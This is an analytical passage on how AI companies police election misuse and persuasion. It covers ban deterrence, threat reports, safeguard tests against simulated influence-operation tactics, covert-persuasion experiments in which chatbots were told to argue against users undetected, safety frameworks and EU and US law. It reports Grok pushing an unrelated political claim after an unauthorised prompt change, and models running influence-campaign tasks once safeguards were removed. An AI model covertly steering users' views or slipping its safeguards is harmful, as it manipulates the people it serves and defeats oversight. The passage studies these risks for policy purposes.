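But the penalty is light. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company catches and bans half of the customers who run fake accounts, and that a banned customer needs $500 to set up again elsewhere. The expected penalty is 0.5 × $500, or $250, for a consultancy that earns $20,000 from the fake accounts. In the earlier example, the expected penalty was $1,000, even though the professional association censured only one offender in 200. The AI company catches offenders 100 times as often but deters them less, because losing an account matters much less to a consultant than losing a reputation.

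The customer can also switch to an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights. Anyone with the right hardware can run such a model, and its maker never sees what they do with it. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models therefore resemble an association's code more than OpenAI's rules do. In a side experiment for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had about two-thirds as much effect on people's opinions as one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The margins of error were wide, but a consultant whom Anthropic bans would still have a persuasive tool.

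Companies can do more by changing their products. OpenAI reported in October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that requests for pictures of election interference now produce cartoon-like illustrations instead of lifelike images. A user who wants a fake photograph of ballot-stuffing does not get one from ChatGPT, so this rule does not depend on deterrence. Professional associations cannot build their codes into their members' tools in this way.

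### What the threat reports disclose

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. In May 2024 it described five covert influence operations that had used its models: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. It judged that none had gained much of an audience through its services.

A model can refuse to help plan a deceptive campaign, but its refusal doesn't stop operations planned without it. In a case from February 2026, ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which is how OpenAI learned about them. Those operations had evidently been planned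 without ChatGPT's help.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven kinds of harm, including influence operations and scams. Anthropic also passed information to the authorities and to other companies where it thought this appropriate. Such sharing makes a ban harder on an operator, who may lose several accounts at once.

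Google's threat analysts also publish a bulletin on influence operations, but Bernard found that a recent edition named no campaign that had used Google's own AI. As with PRSA's short list of sanctions, this could mean that breaches were rare or that detection was weak. Google may also have reported some cases elsewhere.

Case studies help investigators and journalists, and a firm named in one, such as STOIC, can lose respectable clients. But they don't provide a sanction rate or a compliance rate, and a company cannot count the operations it missed.

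The companies could estimate a compliance rate from a sample of ordinary use. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, using a method meant to protect privacy. It found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for advice on how to vote. The same method could estimate how many conversations involve writing for fake personas. Publishing that estimate every few months would show whether the problem was growing, though careful operators could disguise the purpose of their requests.

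### Testing whether the rules hold

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports the company's tests of its own models on 600 election-related requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, the rates fell to 94% and 90%.

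With a failure rate of 6% to 10%, someone who tried ten times would have a 46% to 65% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. Repeated attempts also give the company's monitors more to notice, but the test did not include those monitors.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without that training and those safeguards, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice. The models can therefore do much of the work of such a campaign, but restrictions that Anthropic controls stop them.

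Outsiders have published fewer tests, and the best known are old. In August 2023 The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at groups such as suburban women in their forties, although OpenAI had banned such targeting months earlier. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked four image generators for misleading election pictures and got them in 41% of 160 attempts. Three of the four belonged to companies that had signed the Munich accord just three weeks before, so the test is a better measure of their practices at signing than of what they did later.

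Repeating these tests on current models would cost little, but OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission before anyone tries to bypass its safeguards. Companies have good reasons to stop strangers from probing for weaknesses, but a researcher may have to break a company's rules to find out whether it enforces them, and could lose access. Wang and colleagues found a related problem with the White House commitments. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

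Studies of persuasion have inadvertently tested the rules. In the eight-week experiment, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 to argue against users' views without arousing suspicion, and the chatbots did so in thousands of conversations. The instructions resembled those a dishonest company would write, but the participants had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, so this was not the covert manipulation that Anthropic's policy forbids.

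### How much persuasion there is to restrain

Unlike subliminal advertising, AI persuasion works, at least when people sit down and talk to a chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after talking for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something neutral did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

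The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People also tended to change their views more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

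Rules aimed at deception can miss false claims that the user did not ask for. A user who asks a model for the strongest honest case breaks none of Anthropic's or Google's rules, and the model may still argue better than a champion debater. If some of its claims are false, the person it is talking to will probably not notice, so nobody complains.

The same researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

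Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who took part again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that talked to voters in the last week before an election would not need the effect to last.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

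Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open one.

Much of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money. After five weeks only a third of users had seen the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site. Even then, 40% of users never saw it. Those who saw it more often were not more persuaded, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

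Users who got the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly steered its users would therefore risk losing some of them, which lowers G, the gain from the breach. But the effect was small, and these users sent about as many messages as the others during the study.

If a covert campaign moves every user by 1 point and an open conversation moves each participant by 21, open persuasion needs to reach only about one user in 20 to shift average opinion as much. On the finer scale, it would need to reach about one in ten. Rules that target hidden persuasion thus address the weaker method, at least for chatbots that people use for other things. OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots is one of the few rules that cover open persuasion.

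The comparison has limits. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. They also studied a single issue, on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive one. Finally, a chatbot run by a known company differs from fake accounts on a forum like r/changemyview, where the poster has already invited people to argue and only the persuader's identity is hidden.

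### Whether to test for persuasion before release

The larger AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. The companies have reached different conclusions about persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored "high" on any of them after safeguards. For persuasion, "high" meant that a model's content would influence beliefs as strongly as a person able to bring about change across a whole country. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

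In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It had narrowed the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its published principles for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

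The change makes some sense because other people can answer an election lie as it spreads over days, whereas a released pathogen cannot be recalled. But a threshold in the framework could have restrained OpenAI itself by stopping it from selling a model. The substitutes are a campaigning ban, which restrains OpenAI's customers, and investigations, which begin after a model is already in use.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. DeepMind said the change put into practice its research on how AI manipulates people. In 2024 Anthropic had considered whether to include persuasion in its own commitments and left it out, on the grounds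 that nobody yet understood the ability well enough.

These decisions would be easier to judge if the companies published comparable results. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on the same task and found that all of them could persuade people. Yet a 13-point shift on a policy question after a 14-minute chat is hard to place on either company's scale. It clearly exceeds what a typical human writer can do, but it is well short of proof that one model could change opinion across a country.

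### A promise and a rule

OpenAI's ban on fake endorsements is a rule its customers must follow, and OpenAI can detect a breach and act on it the same day. In the same election update, OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT avoids nudging users towards a political view. Only OpenAI can break that promise and, for the most part, only OpenAI can find out whether it has been broken.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. Outside exposure (the q × R in the deterrence condition) worked quickly because the change was obvious. A subtler change might have lasted much longer, although Velez and his colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear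 in what the chatbot writes. Auditors who asked the same questions every week could therefore spot a change.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to both AI companies and their customers. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.4 billion, a far larger loss than that of an account.

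A regulator has to prove a manipulative technique, a real loss of the person's ability to decide, and significant harm. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, even when a machine is more persuasive than a champion debater. A chatbot that moved opinion on basic income by one point would be a difficult case, because it is hard to identify anyone it harmed.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding, and the European Commission's power to fine companies that neglect them was due to begin in August 2026. OpenAI signed the code three months after dropping persuasion from its own framework. Google and Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused.

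American law covers less of this. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its own practices, as it did when Google broke a promise about cookies, so breaking a firm promise about a chatbot could have consequences. The Munich accord would be hard for the agency to enforce because it hedges its commitments with "seeking to" and "as appropriate." California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it concerns catastrophes involving mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, which leaves out most persuasion.

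OpenAI supports a federal bill that would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about candidates. Bernard noted that neither this bill nor the other one OpenAI endorsed seems to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such material.
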